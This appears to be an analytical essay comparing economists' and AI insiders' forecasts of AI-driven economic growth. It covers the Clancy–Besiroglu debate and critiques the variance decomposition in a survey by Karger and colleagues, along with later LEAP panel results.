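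*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) argues that the model makes the slow tasks too hard to automate. In the model, new ideas come from one common stock and raise productivity across all tasks. In practice, companies would have a strong reason to direct research at whichever task was holding up production. The article also suggests adding a stock of digital workers that grows with investment in AI, which would relieve the shortage of human labour. It doesn't build such a model, so it's unclear how much these changes would speed up growth.

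Even a limited rise in output can mean very fast growth for a while if automation happens quickly. Suppose AI automates a third of the work and the workers it replaces move to other tasks. Output then becomes 1.8 times as large with σ = 0.3, or 2.8 times as large with GATE's elasticity. The table spreads each gain over 20 years and over 5 years, the two periods Korinek and Suh use for full automation.

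| Added growth a year | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.606 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 20 years | 2.9% | 5.3% |
| Over 5 years | 12.3% | 22.9% |

Starting from the slowest case, changing only the speed adds about 9 percentage points to growth, and changing only the elasticity adds about 2. Changing both adds 20, so almost half of the increase comes from the interaction between them. Cunningham's explanation accounts for more of the gap than its rival does here, though partly because the speeds differ fourfold. If one forecaster expected automation to take 20 years and another expected 10, their disagreement about speed would matter only about as much as the difference in elasticity.

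This also explains how GATE can combine weak links with growth above 20%. Weak links limit how large the economy can become with a given share of tasks automated, but not how soon it reaches that size.

### Clancy and Besiroglu on automated research

In the 2023 debate *The Great Inflection?*, Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu set aside most of the disagreement about capability by assuming AI that can do most or all of the tasks people now do, including running companies and designing experiments. Clancy is an economist who was then at Open Philanthropy, and Besiroglu, then at Epoch, later helped to build GATE. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average annual growth rate of the past century, or about 20% a year, for at least a decade. Given such AI, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65% and Clancy put it at 10% to 20%.

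Besiroglu's case rests on automated research. Any number of people can use the same idea at once, so an economy that doubles its workers and machines can double its output with the ideas it already has. It also has twice as many people to find new ideas, so output more than doubles. Growth doesn't keep accelerating today because the human population can grow by only a few percent a year. AI workers could multiply as fast as companies can build chips, and some of them would design better AI.

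Clancy accepted that this feedback loop is possible but doubted it would run quickly. As in Amdahl's law, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research, and Clancy added that the pace rises only if people replaced by machines retrain and help with those tasks. In his example, machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, but each remaining task needs 1% more work because discoveries get harder. The two effects cancel out, and growth stays at 2%. Clancy thought this resembled the 20th century, when machines replaced dockworkers and human calculators without accelerating growth.

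Besiroglu answered that older machines each replaced a small part of production and required expensive changes around them. He said AI could take over many tasks at once, and developers can improve it largely by adding computing power. Even if a quarter of all tasks always remained beyond AI, he expected output to rise by a factor of 10 to 100. The table of elasticities gives a factor of 7 to 34 for that case if workers move to the remaining tasks, so the lower end of his range is plausible.

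The two also disagreed about how long research has to take. Clancy pointed out that diseases progress and crops grow at their own pace, and that engineers learn from building rockets and watching them fail. Besiroglu thought researchers could test a hundred rocket designs at once instead of one a year, and replace some experiments with simulations. Clancy replied that many small obstacles would add up, including regulation, scarce materials and people's preference for human teachers or performers. Industries without such obstacles might improve enormously, but their products would become cheap and account for a smaller share of GDP.

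This gap of about 50 points is hard to reconcile with the claim that only capabilities matter. But the debaters' shared assumption still allowed them to imagine AI with different capabilities. "Most or all" tasks could mean 75% or 100%, and these lead to very different growth if weak links limit output. Clancy agreed that growth could explode if machines did everything, but the obstacles he raised were partly reasons to think they wouldn't. So some of the disagreement is still about what AI will be able to do, and when. The rest is about its effects, which depend on factors such as how long regulators take to allow its use.

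### Three indicators

Shenk divides the dispute into three questions and proposes evidence that could help to answer each.

| Question | Sign of slow growth | Sign of fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI do hard tasks? | Copywriters' wages fall while those of nurses, teachers and tradespeople hold up | Wage gaps between occupations narrow faster than retraining could explain |
| Will institutions let firms use it? | Adoption levels off where licensing and liability rules apply | Adoption speeds up in regulated fields such as health care |
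| Can AI automate innovation? | Research output still depends on the number of researchers | Research output rises with computing power |

The question about hard tasks is mostly about the rate of progress, while the question about institutions is about the effects of a given level of capability. Automated innovation involves both.

In May 2026 Shenk thought the evidence favoured the sceptics so far. In most sectors, fewer than 10% of firms used AI, wage gaps weren't narrowing, and patents per researcher showed no clear change. People who expect explosive growth later can accept this evidence, since they are forecasting a change in the trend.

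Wages may be the least useful indicator because they might not fall until very late. If tasks are weak links, automating some of them makes the others more valuable, so wages for the remaining human work should rise at first. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, average wages grow slightly before they collapse, and in the 5-year scenario they collapse after about three years. A government that saw nurses' pay staying steady could conclude that AI had reached its limit, even if AI was only a few years from doing nurses' work.

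Adoption in hospitals would give an earlier signal than GDP figures and, unlike them, would show whether the delay comes from AI's limited abilities or from institutions. If AI passes every test of medical skill and hospitals still don't use it, the cause is institutional, and better models won't remove the delay.

Mathematics already looks different from other fields in automated innovation, but few of AI's mathematical results will make goods cheaper soon. Drug development matters more for growth, and Shenk would watch whether a larger share of clinical trials succeed.

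## A survey that separated AI capabilities from their economic effects

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, whose median forecast of US growth rose from 2.5% a year to 3.3% when they assumed that AI would surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Cunningham argues that economists and AI insiders disagree about growth because they expect different AI, but that would imply that economists who assume very capable AI should forecast very fast growth.

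The researchers conclude that economists disagree about growth mainly because they differ on what capable AI would do to the economy, and very little because they differ on how soon it will arrive. This is probably true of these economists, but the researchers' calculation supports less than it seems to.

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took each participant about eight hours. As well as economists, it included 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The researchers invited 4,866 experts, of whom about 3% finished. The economists who took part were younger, less experienced and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted their answers by experience and continent. This lowered the economists' median forecast for growth around 2050 under rapid progress from 4.0% to 3.5%.

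### Three scenarios for 2030

Each scenario describes what AI can do at the end of 2030. AI counts as having a capability only if it can do the work as cheaply and reliably as a human professional.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student | Makes rapid advances in solar-cell chemistry, with human assistants | Shortens years of research to months or days |
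| Freelance software jobs | Does about half of those that take a person a day | Does almost all that take up to five days | Outperforms every human freelancer |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher could release after normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some modern homes, more slowly than most people | Do so in any US home, as fast as most people | Do so anywhere in the world, and fix the plumbing |

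Respondents gave the probability that a panel of experts, looking back from the end of 2030, would most often choose each scenario as the best match. These are the average answers:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

Respondents within each group disagreed considerably, which the averages don't show. The middle half of economists put the chance of rapid progress between about 7% and 20%, and the chance of slow progress between 17% and 60%.

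### Growth with and without rapid progress

Respondents forecast average yearly growth over two five-year periods, first with no assumption about AI and then under each scenario. The table gives the medians.

| | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
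| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' forecasts for each scenario are consistent with their overall forecast. For the first period, their medians were 2.0% under slow progress and 2.6% under moderate progress. Weighting the medians for all three scenarios by the scenarios' average probabilities gives 2.5%, the same as the median overall forecast.

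Economists explained the modest figures by pointing to electricity and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity, and to the time it takes to build power plants and data centres. They also expected an ageing population and trade wars to offset some of the gains. The respondents with the highest growth forecasts expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh these obstacles. Karger and colleagues report that some of these respondents doubted that US GDP would still be a relevant measure in such a world, or that the United States would still exist.

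The rise from 2.5% to 3.3% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scenario describes AI at the end of 2030 but the first growth period ends at the start of that year. Respondents were therefore forecasting growth in the years before AI reached the level they had assumed. The later period doesn't have this problem, and the economists' median forecast for it is only 3.5%, far below the 18% in Korinek and Suh's model, in which machines can do every task. The 3.5% median is the simplest evidence against Cunningham's claim.

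### Four sources of variance

To find out what the disagreement is about, the researchers split the total variance of the forecasts into four parts. The split is based on three random draws. The first picks a forecaster, I, the second picks a scenario, R, using that person's probabilities, and the third picks a growth rate, Y, from what the person expects in that scenario. R has only two values, rapid and not rapid, because respondents gave a full range of outcomes only for the rapid scenario and for their overall forecast.

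The law of total variance states that the variance of any quantity is the average variance within groups plus the variance of the groups' averages. Grouping by scenario gives

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | R)] + Var(E[Y | R]).

Within each scenario, one can group again by forecaster:

E[Var(Y | R)] = E[Var(Y | R, I)] + E[Var(E[Y | R, I] | R)].

The first term on the right measures how uncertain each person is about growth in a given scenario, and the second measures how much people disagree about that growth.

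That leaves Var(E[Y | R]), the variance between scenarios. Let g be the gap between average growth if progress is rapid and average growth if it isn't, pooling all forecasters. Someone who gives rapid progress a probability p faces a variance of p(1 − p) × g² from not knowing which scenario will happen. The person's expected growth, using the pooled averages, also rises by g × p compared with someone who rules rapid progress out. Averaging the first quantity over forecasters and taking the variance of the second gives

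Var(E[Y | R]) = E[p(1 − p)] × g² + Var(p) × g².

Only the last term, Var(p) × g², measures disagreement about the odds of rapid progress. The term before it measures people's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen, and would be just as large if they all agreed with each other.

### The researchers' example

The paper illustrates the method with two invented forecasters, also called A and B but unrelated to the pair who disagreed about task lengths.

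| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise | Expected growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8.0% | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6.0% | 2.4% | 2.8% |

A and B both have a standard deviation for growth of 0.9 points if progress is rapid and 0.6 points otherwise. Together they give rapid progress a 25% chance. A contributes four-fifths of that probability, so average growth in the rapid scenario is 0.8 × 8.0 + 0.2 × 6.0 = 7.6%. A contributes two-fifths of the probability of the other scenario, so average growth there is 0.4 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 2.4 = 2.24%. The gap g between the two averages is 5.36 points, and g² is 28.7.

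| Source of variance | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² | 0.47 | 8% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.038 | 0.19 | 3% |
| Uncertainty about which scenario will happen | (0.24 + 0.09) / 2 × 28.7 | 4.74 | 78% |
| Disagreement about the scenarios' odds | 0.15² × 28.7 | 0.65 | 11% |

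(The 0.64 is 0.8 × 0.2 × 2², from the two-point difference between the forecasts for rapid progress. The 0.038 comes from the other scenario in the same way.)

The last two rows show that 89% of the variance lies between scenarios, but most of that is A's and B's own uncertainty. Comparing the two kinds of disagreement requires leaving out both rows about uncertainty. Disagreement about the odds then accounts for 0.65 of the remaining 0.84, or 77%. Another method swaps A's and B's assumptions one at a time and averages over both orders. It attributes 88% of the gap between their expected growth rates to the odds. The figures differ because A forecasts more growth than B in one scenario and less in the other. Those differences partly cancel in the overall forecasts, but the variance method counts both.

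### What the economists disagreed about

The result for the economists' growth forecasts to 2030 is almost the reverse of the example. The last column of the table gives the AI experts' 2050 forecasts of the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| Source of variance | Economists, growth to 2030 | AI experts, labour force in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
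| Uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% | 34.0% |
| Disagreement within a scenario | 16.1% | 61.7% |
| Uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| Disagreement about the scenarios' odds | 0.3% | 0.7% |

More than 80% of the variance in the growth forecasts comes from individual economists' own uncertainty, and the rest comes from disagreement between them. Disagreement about growth in a given scenario accounts for 16.1 percentage points of the variance, while disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities accounts for only 0.3 points.

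Many readers have taken a different figure from the study, the 5.2% of variance that is between scenarios. A thread announcing the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment*, describes this share as "attributable to disagreement about AI capabilities themselves". That is the same mistake as reading the 89% in the example as disagreement between A and B. Of the 5.2%, 4.9 points are each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen, and only 0.3 points are disagreement between economists. The usual reading makes disagreement about capabilities look about 17 times as large as the study calculated. It may also lead readers to compare the 5.2% with the other 94.8%, most of which isn't disagreement either.

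The paper's abstract goes too far in attributing the disagreement to the effects of "highly capable AI systems". Of the 16.1 points, 10.5 come from the combined slow and moderate scenario, where AI is a useful assistant or collaborator. Economists who disagree about growth in that scenario may be disagreeing about trade, immigration or the birth rate. They disagree more about the rapid scenario, where their average forecasts have a standard deviation of roughly 0.9 points, compared with 0.5 in the combined scenario. However, the rapid scenario contributes less to the total because they consider it unlikely.

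Disagreement is much larger in the AI experts' forecasts for the labour force. Nearly all of it is again within scenarios, at 61.7% compared with 0.7% between them. The corresponding figures for economists are 39.7% and 0.2%, so both groups show the same pattern.

### Why disagreement about the odds counts for so little

The last term is Var(p) × g², so it can be small because people agree on the probability of rapid progress or because they expect similar growth with or without it. In the published figures, the total variance of the economists' growth forecasts to 2030 is about 2.23. Given an average probability of 14%, the variance between scenarios implies a gap g of about one percentage point. The economists' probabilities of rapid progress then have a standard deviation of about 8 points, so the last term is 0.08² × 1², or roughly 0.3% of the total variance.

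With a gap that small, disagreement about the odds could not have been the main source of disagreement. If half of the economists were certain of rapid progress and the other half were certain it wouldn't happen, Var(p) would reach its maximum of 0.25 and the last term would be about 0.24. That is still less than the 0.36 from disagreement about growth within scenarios. At the odds the economists actually gave, the two would be equal only if rapid progress added about 7 points to yearly growth instead of one.

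If people think an event will hardly affect growth, their disagreement about its chances can't explain much of their disagreement about growth, so the 0.3% isn't a fault of the method. But it doesn't mean that economists agree about AI progress, and it doesn't apply to people who expect larger effects. For A and B, the same formula gives 11%, because their odds differ more than most economists' do and their gap is more than five times as wide.

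Cunningham's claim is about the gap between most economists and a few forecasters who expect growth of 10% or 30%. The variance calculation describes disagreement among economists who nearly all expect growth of a few percent, so it can't explain why someone outside that group expects 30%. The medians are more useful for that, because they show what economists forecast when they accept much of the outsiders' view of AI.

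### Rate disagreement inside the scenarios

The calculation counts some disagreement about how fast AI will improve as disagreement about its effects, partly because it combines slow and moderate progress. Economists disagreed more about the odds of those two scenarios than about rapid progress, and expected growth to differ by 0.6 percentage points between them. If their odds of moderate against slow progress have a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points, this disagreement adds roughly 0.3² × 0.6² = 0.03 to the variance, a little over 1% of the total. That is about four times the reported 0.3%, but it would reduce the 16.1% only slightly.

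The cut-off in 2030 is a bigger problem for the 2050 forecasts. Under the slow scenario, one AI expert may expect superhuman AI by 2040, while another expects progress to stay slow for good. Their forecasts for the labour force in 2050 would then be very different, and the calculation would count the whole difference as disagreement about AI's effects, even if they agreed completely about what superhuman AI would do to jobs. This can most easily happen in the slow and moderate scenarios, which account for about 52 of the 62 points of disagreement in the AI experts' forecasts. The 61.7% is therefore an upper limit on their disagreement about effects, and the true figure could be considerably lower.

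Two people may also read "rapid" differently, assuming different mixes of abilities or different amounts of progress beyond the scenario's minimum. Karger and colleagues reply that the written explanations were fairly consistent. Respondents who departed from the scenario's text mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

That answers the worry about different mixtures reasonably well, but it raises another. If many respondents assumed weaker robots than the scenario describes, without saying so, their forecasts are for a less capable AI than the one in the paper's conclusion. The reply also doesn't address how far beyond the minimum respondents imagined AI would go.

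The forecasts for different outcomes suggest that respondents had quite different worlds in mind. About a quarter of economists expected growth of at least 5% by 2030 if progress was rapid. Those economists gave a median labour force participation rate of 46.6% for 2050 in the same scenario, compared with 58% for the others. Among superforecasters the figures were 30% and 59%, though only ten superforecasters were in the higher-growth group. The higher-growth groups may think AI replaces people while the others think it assists them, or they may have been imagining better AI.

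### The cap, the dropped answers and the historical data

The researchers counted any growth above 10% a year as 10%, so that a few extreme answers wouldn't dominate the variance. Some AI experts forecast much faster growth than that. Removing the cap would probably strengthen the researchers' conclusion, even though the cap narrows the gap between scenarios and so seems to bias the result against Cunningham. Suppose that 95% of forecasters expect 3.5% growth under rapid progress and 5% expect 30%. Their average forecast is 3.8% with the cap and 4.8% without it. If the average forecast without rapid progress is 2.3%, removing the cap nearly triples the squared gap between scenarios (g²). The variance among forecasters within the rapid-progress scenario, which reflects disagreement about effects, rises 17-fold.

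Dropping incoherent answers is harder to defend. The survey didn't ask for a full range of outcomes under slow or moderate progress, so the researchers calculated it from each person's overall forecast, forecast under rapid progress and probability of rapid progress. Sometimes the overall range was too narrow to fit the other two answers, and the calculation gave a negative variance for slow or moderate progress. This happened with 11% to 21% of economists' answers, depending on the question, and the researchers excluded them.

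A forecaster can give consistent answers and still fail this check. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress an 8% chance and expects it to bring 15% growth, but otherwise expects 2% with a standard deviation of one point. Respondents gave their 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, which for this forecaster would be about 0.8%, 2.1% and 4.0% overall. These figures barely reflect the rapid-progress scenario, because an outcome with an 8% chance lies almost entirely above the 90th percentile. A normal curve fitted to them has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, but the gap between the two scenarios alone implies about 3.5 points, so the researchers would discard the forecast.

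The people most likely to be discarded this way are those who think rapid progress is unlikely but would transform the economy, and including them would widen the gap. Karger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an incoherent result may come from the fitted curve rather than from the person's beliefs. They also found that separate checks on the median forecasts hardly changed the main results, but those checks don't show how including the discarded answers would affect the variance calculation.

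The survey also displayed past growth rates next to each question, and the researchers suggest that respondents may have relied on them too much. If so, the headline forecasts are too low. But the comparison between the two kinds of disagreement might still hold. If seeing those rates moved every forecast halfway towards the historical average, it would have cut both g² and the variance among forecasters within each scenario to a quarter, and left their ratio unchanged.

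The question about scenarios may also have affected the odds respondents gave, because it included an earlier panel's expectation that about 22% of its members would choose rapid progress. If respondents moved their answers towards that figure, the survey measured less disagreement about capabilities than it otherwise would have.

Finally, Karger and colleagues accept that their sample may not include the people who expect the fastest progress, and that even the rapid scenario may be too slow to represent them. They respond that the AI experts' forecasts reflect some of this view, since the median AI expert gave a 10% chance of growth of at least 6.5% in the first period if progress was rapid. But only 27 people from industry took part, and the answers of so few volunteers can't show how the leaders of AI companies would have answered.

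### The February 2026 panel

A second group of experts answered a shorter version of the survey between 9 February and 2 March 2026. They belong to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. The table compares the economists' medians in the two groups.

| | Original survey | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of slow progress | 40% | 25% |
| Chance of moderate progress | 50% | 50% |
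| Chance of rapid progress | 10% | 20% |
| Growth 2025–2029, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Growth 2025–2029, if rapid | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Growth 2045–2049, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Growth 2045–2049, if rapid | 3.5% | 4.0% |

LEAP's economists thought rapid progress was twice as likely as the other group of economists did, but the two groups' growth forecasts were nearly the same. Karger and colleagues see the higher odds as early evidence that people now expect faster progress. But the groups contain different economists, so the higher odds may not mean that anyone changed their mind.

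The similar growth forecasts follow from the same narrow gap in beliefs about capabilities, so they don't independently confirm that those beliefs matter little. If rapid progress adds one point to growth, raising its probability from 10% to 20% adds only 0.1 points to the overall forecast, which is easily lost when people round their answers. The half-point rise in the overall forecast for 2045–2049 is more than the change in odds would explain. LEAP's economists also expected half a point more growth from rapid progress itself, so they differ a little about effects too.

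An earlier LEAP question about capabilities asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario, and the institute's report presented the answers as probabilities. But expecting 23% of a panel to choose "rapid" is different from giving rapid progress a 23% chance, and the institute corrected the wording after criticism recorded under *Introducing LEAP*. The 2026 question asked for the chance that "rapid" would be the most common choice, which is closer to a probability of the scenario but still depends on the panel's judgment.

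Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) that individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts each account for roughly half of the variation across all questions. Disagreement accounts for only a sixth of the variation in the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030, so those forecasts are not typical of forecasts about AI. US growth over five years has a familiar average that all forecasters can start from.

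Surprising advances in AI could lead economists to think rapid progress is much more likely. But if they raised its probability to 50% without changing their views about its effects, their average growth forecast to 2030 would rise by less than half a percentage point.

### A better test of Cunningham's claim

In more recent answers, LEAP experts still forecast growth far below 30% under rapid AI progress. In June and July 2026, the median expert forecast 5% growth in advanced economies in 2050 if progress is rapid by 2030, and gave a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Growth of 5% would be a large increase from the average of about 2% a year over the past two decades, but it is much closer to the economists' forecasts in the original survey than to GATE's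 projections.

Cunningham could answer that "rapid" AI falls short of the AI that insiders expect. In the scenario, people still set direction, and AI has to outperform them at most tasks rather than all. In models where the slowest tasks limit output, going from most tasks to all can raise growth from 4% to 18%. An economist could accept that reasoning and still forecast 3.5% growth, because some human work remains.

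A survey could test this by asking economists to forecast growth over the ten years after AI can do every task, including physical work, at least as well and as cheaply as people. If they forecast 15% or 20%, Cunningham is right that economists and insiders disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do. If they still forecast 4%, the disagreement is about economics.

Asking about growth from the date AI reaches that level, instead of from a fixed year, would also remove the problem of progress after 2030. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's members when the rapid scenario would arrive. A complete test would also require asking the same people how fast the economy would grow from that date, and including some of those who expect 30% growth.
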